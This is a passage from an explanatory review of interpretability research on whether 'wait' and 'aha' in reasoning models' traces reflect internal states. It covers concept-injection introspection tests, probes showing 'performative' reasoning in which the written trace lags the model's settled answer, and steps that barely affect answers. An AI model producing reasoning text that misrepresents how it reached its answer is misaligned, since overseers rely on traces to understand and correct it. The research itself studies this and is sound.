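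The first two are close to Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The third excludes their example, in which Gemini could infer its temperature setting from the sentence it had just written.

Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with an invented case. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The statement is accurate and has the right cause, but nothing in the network registered the thought before the word came out. An "aha" could arise the same way, if a change of approach made the word more probable without the model first registering the change.

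### Injected thoughts

Lindsey tested Claude models using concept injection. To get the activation pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before naming the concept, so it couldn't have noticed the injection by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, which rules out a general bias towards "yes".

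In one trial, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and the model described a thought about loudness or shouting that seemed "overly intense". The experiment supports the claim that the model detected the pattern and identified its topic, but Lindsey warns that other details, such as the thought seeming "overly intense", may be embellishment.

In a further experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word it brought to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" pattern to the activations before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have the same effect.

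This result is relevant when a user pastes an "aha" into a model's turn. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer depended partly on its activations before the word. At least some models can therefore use earlier activations to tell words they chose from words that someone else supplied. They can also be misled, since the model treated a false intention as it would a real one. The reasons it invented resemble those people give when they don't know what prompted their insights.

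In Opus 4.1, the test for detecting injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way up the model's layers, and the forced-word test worked best just over halfway up. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign of several narrow abilities rather than one general ability to introspect, and acknowledges that neither test directly demonstrates the fourth requirement.

### Injections the model had to remember

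In the detection test, Lindsey kept adding the pattern while Claude answered, so the model might have been reacting to a disturbance happening at that moment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled this out by altering only the cache for earlier text and stopping before they asked whether the model had detected anything. They then measured how likely it was to say "yes", mainly using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which anyone can download.

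When Qwen was asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without the injection and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document that contained Janus's account of information flow and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The increase came almost entirely when there was an injection to detect, so the document's argument that models can introspect did not simply make Qwen say yes regardless.

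The signal was stronger inside the network than in its answers. The researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, which the network normally does only at the end. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. A model can therefore answer "no" even when layers shortly before the output give "yes" a high probability.

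They also gave Qwen a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Reading the answer from layer 62, they recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.17. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

In a blog post, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that their work contradicts the belief that language models have no persistent state between tokens. But the injected concept was independent state, which an unedited cache normally lacks.

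The results depend on the wording of the prompt in ways the researchers can't explain. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", average accuracy across trials with and without an injection reached 84%. The document that helped most was meaningless filler text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted answers towards "yes" on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and in several conditions this shift was larger than the one on the introspection question. Answers to clear-cut factual questions barely changed.

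### Reasons for doubt

An independent attempt to reproduce Lindsey's detection test on Llama-3.1-405B had no successes in 400 trials. The model wrote normally but didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, and it named the concept but wrote nonsense when the injection was strong. The attempt used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, either of which might explain the failure. Still, it shows that size and ordinary chat training don't guarantee the ability to detect an injected concept.

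Llama may have had a signal that never reached its answers. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that the probability of "yes" rose in its intermediate layers and was then suppressed near the end. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that detection does not depend on the concept. The models they tested could detect something unusual but often guessed a common word, such as "apple", when asked what it was.

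Singh and colleagues make a more basic objection. They found that models could not reliably tell a change injected into their processing from a matching change to the input text. A model might therefore be detecting anything odd in its context, without being aware that the oddity is in its own processing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether their signal can be used to distinguish the two cases, and they don't claim that their model monitors its own thoughts.

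*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how one such detector works. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, some features in the late layers, which the study calls gates, push the model towards its default answer that there is no injected thought. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers disabled the evidence carriers, gate activity rose again.

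Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to general features of text, including emphatic interjections and informal transitions. The circuit therefore looks more like a collection of parts with other uses than a faculty for introspection. That would make sense, since ordinary training doesn't include injected concepts.

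The same study found that a model's denials are also unreliable. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that when the study's researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Base models could not detect injections, so later training seems to affect both whether a model can report one and whether it will.

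These criticisms matter more for the claim that models are aware of their thoughts than for the argument about "aha". Even a crude detector shows that earlier activations can affect later words without passing through the text. But it would support only a crude report, closer to "something is odd" than to "I see where I went wrong".

### From an injected thought to an ordinary "aha"

None of these experiments shows that a model uses such access when it writes "aha" in a reasoning trace. In most of them, researchers injected an artificial pattern, told the model that it might be there, and asked about it, whereas a reasoning model writes "aha" without being asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses to injected patterns suggested introspection.

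Injection is informative because it separates the model's internal state from the text, whereas in an ordinary trace the two change together. Suppose a model writes x = 3, then x = −3 five lines later, and then "wait". It might be using a result it computed several tokens earlier and never wrote down. It might have detected the contradiction by rereading its own lines. Or it might have learned that people tend to write "wait" after lines like these. The trace would look the same in all three cases, but only the first would meet Lindsey's requirement that the influence be internal.

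A "wait" could also have a real internal cause without being a report, because a model can apparently detect automatically that something doesn't fit. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right width with no count in its J-space. It could also spot a French sentence in a Spanish passage after the researchers had overwritten "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space.

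Part of a network might detect an error in the same way and make "wait" more probable, without representing the error in a form the model could describe or reason about. The word would then be a useful sign that something had gone wrong, but more like a reflex than a statement. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 writes "wait" far more often after a planted error, which could happen whether or not the model represents the error in such a form.

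## Does anything change inside a model around the words "wait" and "aha"?

Other researchers have studied what happens when a reasoning model writes "wait" without an injected concept. They measured which answer the model was heading for at each point in ordinary traces. They found large and often sudden changes, and some evidence that low confidence helps cause "wait", but they have had much less success matching particular words to particular changes.

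### Where a model is heading

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve. The researchers treated each paragraph of a trace as one step and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from an unfinished trace.

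The first was a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. It took a weighted mix of the activations at every position so far and gave a probability for each of the four answer options. On R1's traces for MMLU questions left out of the probe's training, it predicted the model's eventual answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A probe that used only one position was right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A control probe trained on random answers reached 28%, which suggests that the main probe was reading information already present rather than solving the questions itself.

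The second method was forced answering. The researchers cut the trace short, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and read the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D.

For the third, they gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the text seemed to be leading to. Gemini was not supposed to solve the question and could reply that it was too early to tell.

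When the probe and the forced answer already match the final answer but the outside reader sees no sign of it, the model is further along than its text shows. This was common on MMLU. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given one option a probability above 90% before the trace began, and this remained steady throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", meaning that there is a mismatch, not that the model intends to deceive. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy, and for R1 they improved at about the same rate.

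Part of the gap on MMLU arises because Gemini was instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether other models use this information by removing the component of their activations that pointed towards the answer. On a set of logic questions, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 38% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, and in 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. At least some of the information that a probe can pick up therefore helps to determine the answer.

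### Fewer turning points in confident responses

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label turning points in each trace. It marked a step as a reconsideration if the model questioned its earlier reasoning ("Hmm", "But wait") and as backtracking if the model corrected itself ("No, that's wrong"). The label closest to "aha" was realisation, which it used when a new insight changed the model's direction ("Oh", "I see now").

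They then separated out the responses in which the probe gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this standard. These responses contained about half as many turning points per step as the others, whereas the rates should be equal if a model wrote "wait" merely for show.

| Turning points per 1,000 steps | R1, confident throughout | R1, other responses | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other responses |
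|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realisation | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

The table doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Responses with no real doubt about the answer still contained turning points at roughly half the usual rate. The figures for realisations are based on few cases, because only about one step in 110 was labelled a realisation even in R1's less confident responses.

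Difficulty could explain some of the difference. A hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and prompt the language people use when they struggle, without either causing the other. A model that had learned only to write "wait" on hard-looking questions would produce a similar table.

The labels can also introduce error. Kou and colleagues had ten experts agree on which of 60 sentences from OLMo-3 really revised an earlier step, and compared the results with labels from two language models. According to the experts, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One model's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. The other model's results were close to the experts', so labels from a language model can be good, but researchers need to check them.

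### Matching a word to a moment

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the same team, describes a response in which R1's text and the probe's prediction changed together. The question was what the line "print tuple[0]" would output in Python 3. The line works in Python 2, but Python 3 requires brackets around whatever it prints. At first the probe predicted option B, the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 turned to the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction swung sharply to option C.

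This is the published example closest to what people expect of an "aha". The model had settled on an answer, something about the problem came up that undermined it, and both the text and the internal leaning changed. But they changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from this example which change caused the other.

To see whether this was typical, Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20%, and checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one. For GPT-OSS on the same questions, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without one.

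On GPQA, where the reasoning seemed more genuine, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's turning points also tended to come before shifts, as if writing the words had helped cause them. The results changed substantially when the researchers varied the size of the shift or the length of the window, and they concluded that turning points and shifts had no consistent relationship in time.

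Some of this mismatch is expected even if the words are accurate. Suppose a model already favours C and then finds a much simpler argument for it. "Oh, I see now" would be a fair description, but a probe that tracks only the choice between A, B, C and D would show no change. The probe would also show no change if the model discovered that a method had failed but had no better answer to turn to. These experiments therefore test only whether the words coincide with a change of answer, and a person might also use them to mean other things.

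### Sudden jumps

Studies that follow the answer itself give a clearer picture of how suddenly it can change. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut traces short at many points, had the model answer immediately, and measured the probability of the right answer. If the answer was 204, they multiplied the probabilities of its digits:

P(204) = P(2) × P(0 after 2) × P(4 after 20)

They expected this probability to climb gradually, but it often jumped within a short stretch. To locate the jump, at each position they subtracted the average of the four measurements before it from the average of the four after it. They placed the jump where this difference was largest. For example, if the four earlier values average 0.15 and the four later ones 0.85, the difference is 0.70.

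This procedure finds a "jump" in any trace, because some position always has the largest difference. The location of a jump therefore means little without its size. If the probability rose steadily from 0 to 1 over a hundred measurements, the procedure would still pick a point, although the difference there would be only about 0.05.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence to compare how much each sentence raised the model's confidence. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model that Boppana and colleagues used, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In most of these traces, a single sentence took the model from having no clear answer to having its final one. Confidence then stayed more than halfway to its final level for the rest of the trace.

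The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5. This rule guaranteed a substantial rise but didn't require it to happen in one sentence. They call the point where the rise happens the commitment boundary. It typically came after 13% to 23% of the trace in the Google model they tested, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

Some models also went through one or more wrong answers in many traces before settling on another. If stopped at one of those points, they would have given the wrong answer with fairly high confidence. A probe trained on some of the mathematics traces could distinguish temporary answers from final ones using the activations. In 92% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on other mathematics questions, it detected the final commitment at the boundary or within the next two sentences.

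As in the invented water-lily example, a large jump may only reflect what the text has just made obvious. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers a way to separate an internal commitment from a visible one on yes-or-no questions. At each token, the researchers compute the difference between the model's scores for the two answers,

δ = score(yes) − score(no)

and convert it into a probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e^−δ). When δ is 2, for instance, the probability is about 0.88. They note when this leaning settles on the eventual answer and when a program can first read that answer in the text. If the leaning settles first, the model has a positive "lead". An "aha" written during that lead could tell a reader something that the text had not yet revealed.

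### Before the jump and after it

Hwang and colleagues sorted every "wait" by whether it came before or after the jump. They call the earlier ones "rethink" waits ("Wait, but actually …") and the later ones "recall" waits ("Wait, but let me double-check …"). Their examples fit the names well, but the sorting depends only on position. A "wait" 3,000 tokens before the jump counts as rethinking even if the model only repeated itself afterwards.

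They also plotted the distance from the jump to the nearest "wait" on either side and found that it was often short. Because "wait" is so common, there will often be one near any given point, so closeness alone isn't strong evidence of a link.

A comparison between two models built on the same base is more informative. DeepSeek trained R1-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000 reasoning traces. A "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the right answer. The s1.1 model used about one and a half times as many such waits, so it had apparently learned to use the word more thoroughly than it had learned when the word was useful. The comparison doesn't show that R1-32B's answer improves more often after "wait" than after other words, and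 Hwang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

Scalena and colleagues ran a simpler test on three models. On each side of the boundary, they counted how many sentences had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. "Wait" was about as common before the boundary as after it, and none of the words became consistently more or less common across the models. A reader who sees "wait" therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the model's answer is still open.

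"Wait" appears while the model is still searching for the answer and keeps appearing long after the answer has settled, rather than clustering immediately after the jump. This makes it a poor indicator of when the model found the answer.

### What makes a model write "wait"

Some activity in the network will always make "wait" more likely, so the question is whether that activity reflects the state of the reasoning or only the choice of word.

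Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They used a tool called a crosscoder to break the activations after layer 15 into 32,768 features, each a recurring pattern that may correspond to some recognisable property of the text. Then they took 620 traces that stopped just before the first "wait" and estimated each feature's contribution:

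contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

Features with a positive figure promote the word, and those with a negative figure suppress it. The researchers studied the 50 features at each end of the scale by adding them to the model's activations, or subtracting them, as it wrote.

Many of the features that promoted "wait" seemed to concern little more than the word itself. When the researchers added them strongly, the model wrote "WaitWait…", and when they subtracted them, "wait" disappeared. The features that suppressed "wait" had more varied effects on the reasoning. Adding one made the model start the problem over, and adding another made it repeatedly write that it didn't know. Changing some features in one direction made the model finish its answer, and changing them in the other made it keep reasoning.

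So the model's state just before "wait" includes information that can affect what kind of reasoning comes next. But the demonstration is crude, because the examples come from a single prompt, about three prime numbers that add up to 100, and at the highest setting the researchers added a pattern one and a half times as large as the model's own activation. Adding a pattern that large shows how a feature can change the text, but doesn't show how much it normally does.

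*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) comes closer to separating the reasoning from the word. The researchers ran passages with backtracking through a base model and extracted a pattern from its activations shortly before the backtracking began. Adding this pattern to a reasoning model's activations made the model backtrack more. The pattern hardly overlapped with the directions that directly raise the probability of "wait" and similar words, so the researchers infer that it represents something more abstract that leads to backtracking.

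Doubt is the best candidate for what changes inside a model around the word "wait". *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked at points where a model had just proposed an answer mid-trace. In every model tested, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed at least half the time. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with confidence changed the probability of these words. Unlike the studies of timing, this experiment intervened on the suspected cause, and its result supports the view that low confidence helps to produce "wait".

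The same result also suggests that the model writes "wait" partly out of habit. If half or more of all proposed answers are followed by "wait" or something like it, the word must often appear when nothing has gone wrong. So confidence seems to affect how often the model follows a routine of checking, without fully explaining why it checks.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests where the doubt might come from. The preference that led a model to choose an answer can't by itself reveal a mistake, because it favours that answer. But the researchers found that models also store a separate evaluation of an answer they have given, which predicts which errors they will be able to correct. The researchers hypothesise that reasoning models have learned to use this evaluation in the middle of a trace to trigger backtracking.

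### Doubt more than discovery

Several other findings fit the idea that "wait" is more likely when a model is having difficulty. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability that R1-32B assigned to "Wait" as the first word of each new paragraph. That probability averaged 15.4% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 25.8% in those that ended in a wrong one. "Alternatively" was also more likely in the traces with wrong answers (9.0%, compared with 3.7%), while "Therefore" was less likely (1.6%, compared with 4.1%).

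*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that dense bursts of backtracking were also more common in failed attempts at competition mathematics. Under one of its stricter definitions, 77% to 80% of correct traces on the 2024 problems contained a burst, compared with more than 98% of wrong ones. The first burst typically came earlier in correct traces, after about 2,500 words instead of 3,500. Longer traces have more chances to contain a burst, which may explain some of the difference.

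Difficulty has a similar effect on wording. *Understanding Aha Moments* compares four small models trained on R1's traces with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. The R1-trained models tended to open sentences with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Okay", the others with words like "First" or "Determine". To measure the balance, the researchers added up the probabilities of words from each list at the start of a sentence and took

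log(P(conversational words)) − log(P(calculating words))

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value above zero means that the conversational words are more likely. As logic and arithmetic puzzles got harder, the average rose in both groups, but only the R1-trained models moved above zero.

The paper's evidence that reflective sentences express uncertainty is weaker. Sentences such as "Hmm." had low average probabilities, but a low probability means only that the model could easily have written something else. There are far more ways to begin reconsidering a problem than to restate one of its conditions, so the probabilities would differ even if the model were equally sure of its answer.

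The paper also argues that the "aha moment" changes how a model perceives difficulty, because easy and hard problems become less distinct in the deeper layers of the R1-trained models. Its separation score runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the groups overlap heavily. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the R1-trained model fell from 0.007 to −0.045, while the ordinary one rose from −0.010 to 0.010. The groups overlapped almost completely in both models at every depth, so there was little separation to lose. The paper also compares whole models with different training, so it can't show that anything happens at the moment one of them writes "wait".

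*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes "wait" as a model's uncertainty put into words, and argues that the uncertainty is "informationally inert" until the model writes it down. That claim is too strong, because the model's attention keys and values also carry forward results it hasn't written down. Writing "wait" may still make the doubt easier to act on. The paper also cites work in which about 800 training examples were enough to instil or suppress such expressions of doubt, which suggests that they are more a habit of language than a rare ability.

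These studies provide reasonable evidence that low confidence is one cause of "wait", alongside imitation and routine checking. The evidence that the word signals a discovery is much weaker, because its timing doesn't match the moments when the model's answer settles.

"Aha" itself has received far less attention. Boppana and colleagues found that realisations were rarer in responses with a settled answer, but this doesn't establish whether they express doubt or discovery. In some of the remaining responses the model stayed unsure, while in others it began unsure and then found the answer, and the counts don't separate these two kinds of response.

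Even R1-Zero's famous "aha moment" reads more like doubt, because it introduced a second check of the working and no new idea.

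## Does the answer depend on the passages where a model says "wait" or "aha"?

Low confidence makes a model more likely to write "wait", but the passage that follows may not improve the answer. If a model would give the same answers without such passages, a reader who wants to know how it reached an answer could skip them. Researchers have tested whether answers depend on these passages by comparing traces with and without a change of approach, by altering single steps, and by adding or banning particular words.

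### A million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the largest comparison, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected more than a million traces from three small models. They trained the models with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used and saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint attempted the same problems eight times at each of four temperatures. The smallest model, a Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, attempted mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama attempted only the mathematics.

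To find reasoning shifts, a program first searched each trace for a phrase such as "wait", "hold on" or "I was wrong". OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the model had dropped its earlier idea, and unclear cases counted as no shift. By this standard, 6.31% of traces contained a shift. In a check of 20 traces, GPT-4o matched the majority of human annotators 90% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time, so even people find it hard to tell when a model has changed its approach.

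d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for something stricter, which they define for a problem at a given checkpoint. It has three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model solved the problem in less than a fraction δ₁ of its attempts.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, less than a fraction δ₂ of its attempts contained a shift.
3. At this checkpoint, P(correct, given a shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

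They usually set all three thresholds to one in eight. With eight attempts per checkpoint, the first two conditions then mean that no earlier attempt solved the problem or contained a shift. Suppose that two of the eight attempts at the next checkpoint contain a shift and are right, and that one of the other six is right. Accuracy is 100% among attempts with a shift and 37.5% (three of eight) overall. The difference of 62.5 percentage points easily meets the third condition.

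Across all three tasks, only 1.79% of samples met the definition of an "aha moment". But the definition is narrow, and close to DeepSeek's story of a model that learns to solve a problem by reconsidering it. It excludes cases where the model could already solve the problem or where its new idea is wrong, although people's insights are often wrong. This low rate therefore doesn't show that models rarely change their approach when they write "aha".

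### What the pooled figure hides

The paper's most striking figures are for its smallest model, which answered correctly in 2.57% of traces with an ordinary shift and 16.44% of those without one. The figures differ greatly between the three tasks.

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
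| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, whether it changed its approach or not. But these puzzles supplied about 83% of the traces with a shift and only 41% of those without, so they dragged down the first group's average much further. Leaving them out raises the two figures to about 15% and 28%. Traces without a shift are then less than twice as likely to be correct, compared with more than six times in the pooled figures. (The difference in percentage points barely changes, from 13.9 to about 12.9.)

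In the crosswords, traces with a shift were correct more often than those without one. That result is fragile because it rests on about a thousand shifted traces from 130 clues. About two-thirds of the correct shifted traces came from the two lowest temperatures, where a model's eight attempts at a clue are likely to be nearly identical, so a few clues the model happened to solve could count many times. The crossword instructions also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so some of these shifts may not have been spontaneous.

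Hard problems could explain much of the gap in mathematics, because they prompt changes of approach and also lead to wrong answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for temperature. In mathematics, the gap shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 for the smallest model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for the larger Qwen, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. In the crosswords, the advantage of a shift fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which they could not distinguish from zero.

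The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that shifts cause errors, because some attempts at a problem may start worse than others, and the model has more reason to change course in those. Similarly, houses that firefighters visit are more likely to burn down than houses they don't visit, but the firefighters don't cause the fires. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe shifts both as "harmful" and as symptoms of instability, but their evidence only supports calling them symptoms.

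It is also unclear how far the results apply to stronger models. The mathematics instructions limited each response to 750 tokens, while reasoning models often write thousands. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1 but give conflicting figures for how often its mathematics traces contained a shift: at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the tables. R1 also solved only 54% of the problems when it didn't shift, compared with 66% for the far smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen, possibly because the token limit cut R1's reasoning short.

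They also measured uncertainty, using the average of

H = −Σ p log p

over a response, where p is the probability of each possible next token. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the crosswords, an increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty roughly doubled the odds of a shift, but in mathematics it cut them by about 40%. The mathematics result fits poorly with the evidence that low confidence prompts "wait". However, an average over a whole response may miss a brief moment of doubt.

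### Telling a model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the models on the same problems again, adding the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy on the crosswords rose by less than half a point. Of the two larger models, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics rose by 6.0 points and Llama's fell by 4.2.

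An added "wait" may help the model find a mistake it would otherwise have missed, even though the word doesn't reflect the model's state. But the experiment doesn't isolate the word's effect. Every wording tested was a prompt to reconsider, so the gain might have come from the second attempt alone.

They suggest using such prompts mainly when a model is uncertain. In a test with 500 mathematics problems, the odds of a right answer after the prompt were much higher when the model was more uncertain in its first attempt. In a much larger sample from the same model, this link almost disappeared.

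### Altering one step at a time

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) treated each sentence of a reasoning trace as a step, altered it, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They have since added models released in 2026, and the paper now covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

They cut the trace off just after the step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability P of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. To alter a step, they added or subtracted up to 3 from its numbers. They took four measurements, with the step original or altered and with the earlier steps original or altered, and combined them into a True Thinking Score:

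TTS = ½ × ( |P(step original, earlier steps original) − P(step altered, earlier steps original)| + |P(step original, earlier steps altered) − P(step altered, earlier steps altered)| )

Suppose a model works out that the answer is 42 and then checks it. With the earlier working intact, the probability of "42" is 0.90 after the original check and 0.88 after an altered one. With the earlier working altered, it is 0.60 after the original check and 0.10 after the altered one. The score is

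½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26

The first difference alone would make the check look useless, but the second shows that the model relies on it when the rest of its working is wrong. If the four probabilities were instead 0.900, 0.898, 0.100 and 0.104, the score would be 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative".

On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B had little measured effect. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, so the result isn't limited to passages of checking and second thoughts.

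One low-scoring passage begins with "Wait". A model had found that the side of an octagon was 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It wrote that it would work this out more accurately, used more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. The passage didn't affect the answer, but a person who checks a sum and finds it correct doesn't change the answer either. A better test is whether the model would follow a check that disagreed with its earlier working. In some of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model ignored a correct check and gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps before it.

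The score can also be low for steps that matter. Near the start of a long trace, the model might give the eventual answer a probability of 0.001 whether or not a step has been altered. That step would then score almost zero, even if every later step depended on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as this problem would cause them to.

The researchers found some support for the score by deleting steps. When they removed the lower-scoring half of a trace and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly. But the model had written the remaining steps with the deleted ones still in its context. If "wait" had led it to a better method, that method could stay in the trace after the word was deleted.

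### Can the score test a step made only of words?

A sentence such as "Wait, something is wrong here" contains no numbers to alter, so Zhao and colleagues delete it and compare the results with and without it. The resulting score measures only the sentence's immediate effect on the answer, because the test makes the model answer before it can write anything more. But any benefit of "wait" should come from what the model writes next, so even a "wait" that would have led the model to correct its solution is almost certain to score low.

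For everyday questions, the researchers had another model rewrite the steps to make them misleading. For example, it changed a statement that bookstores sell books and periodicals into one about train stations. This works for factual claims, but "wait" on its own isn't a claim, so it can't be made false. To measure its effect properly, researchers would have to replace it, let the model continue many times, and compare the final answers.

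Zhao and colleagues also found that the same written check can be useful or useless depending on the model's activations, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model is using it. They subtracted the average activations for steps that scored zero from those for steps that scored at least 0.9. Then, in cases where a model had written a correct check but still answered wrongly, they added the difference to its activations as it processed the check. At the most effective layer, this corrected about 51% of the answers.

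### Adding "wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. When the model tried to finish its reasoning, their software could add "Wait" and make it continue, several times if necessary. This raised its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 50% to 57%, or about two more correct answers out of 30.

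Later tests were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the answers hardly changed, and the models often repeated earlier responses, though on some they switched back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens, deleting its final answer and adding "Wait" to make it continue the same trace. It used more tokens, but the extra reasoning did not restore the accuracy gains that longer traces had given before this training.

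One "wait" can also lead to more. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting a single "wait" into a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output raised the probability of another "wait" at the following positions about a hundredfold. Later waits in a cluster may therefore result more from the first one than from any new doubt.

### Banning "wait"

If these words were essential, models should do much worse without them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by making 17 words almost impossible for models to write. They included "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "ah", as well as common words such as "but", "now" and "any". The table gives the accuracy of three models on mathematics competitions before and after the ban, with the change in average length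 of their reasoning in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
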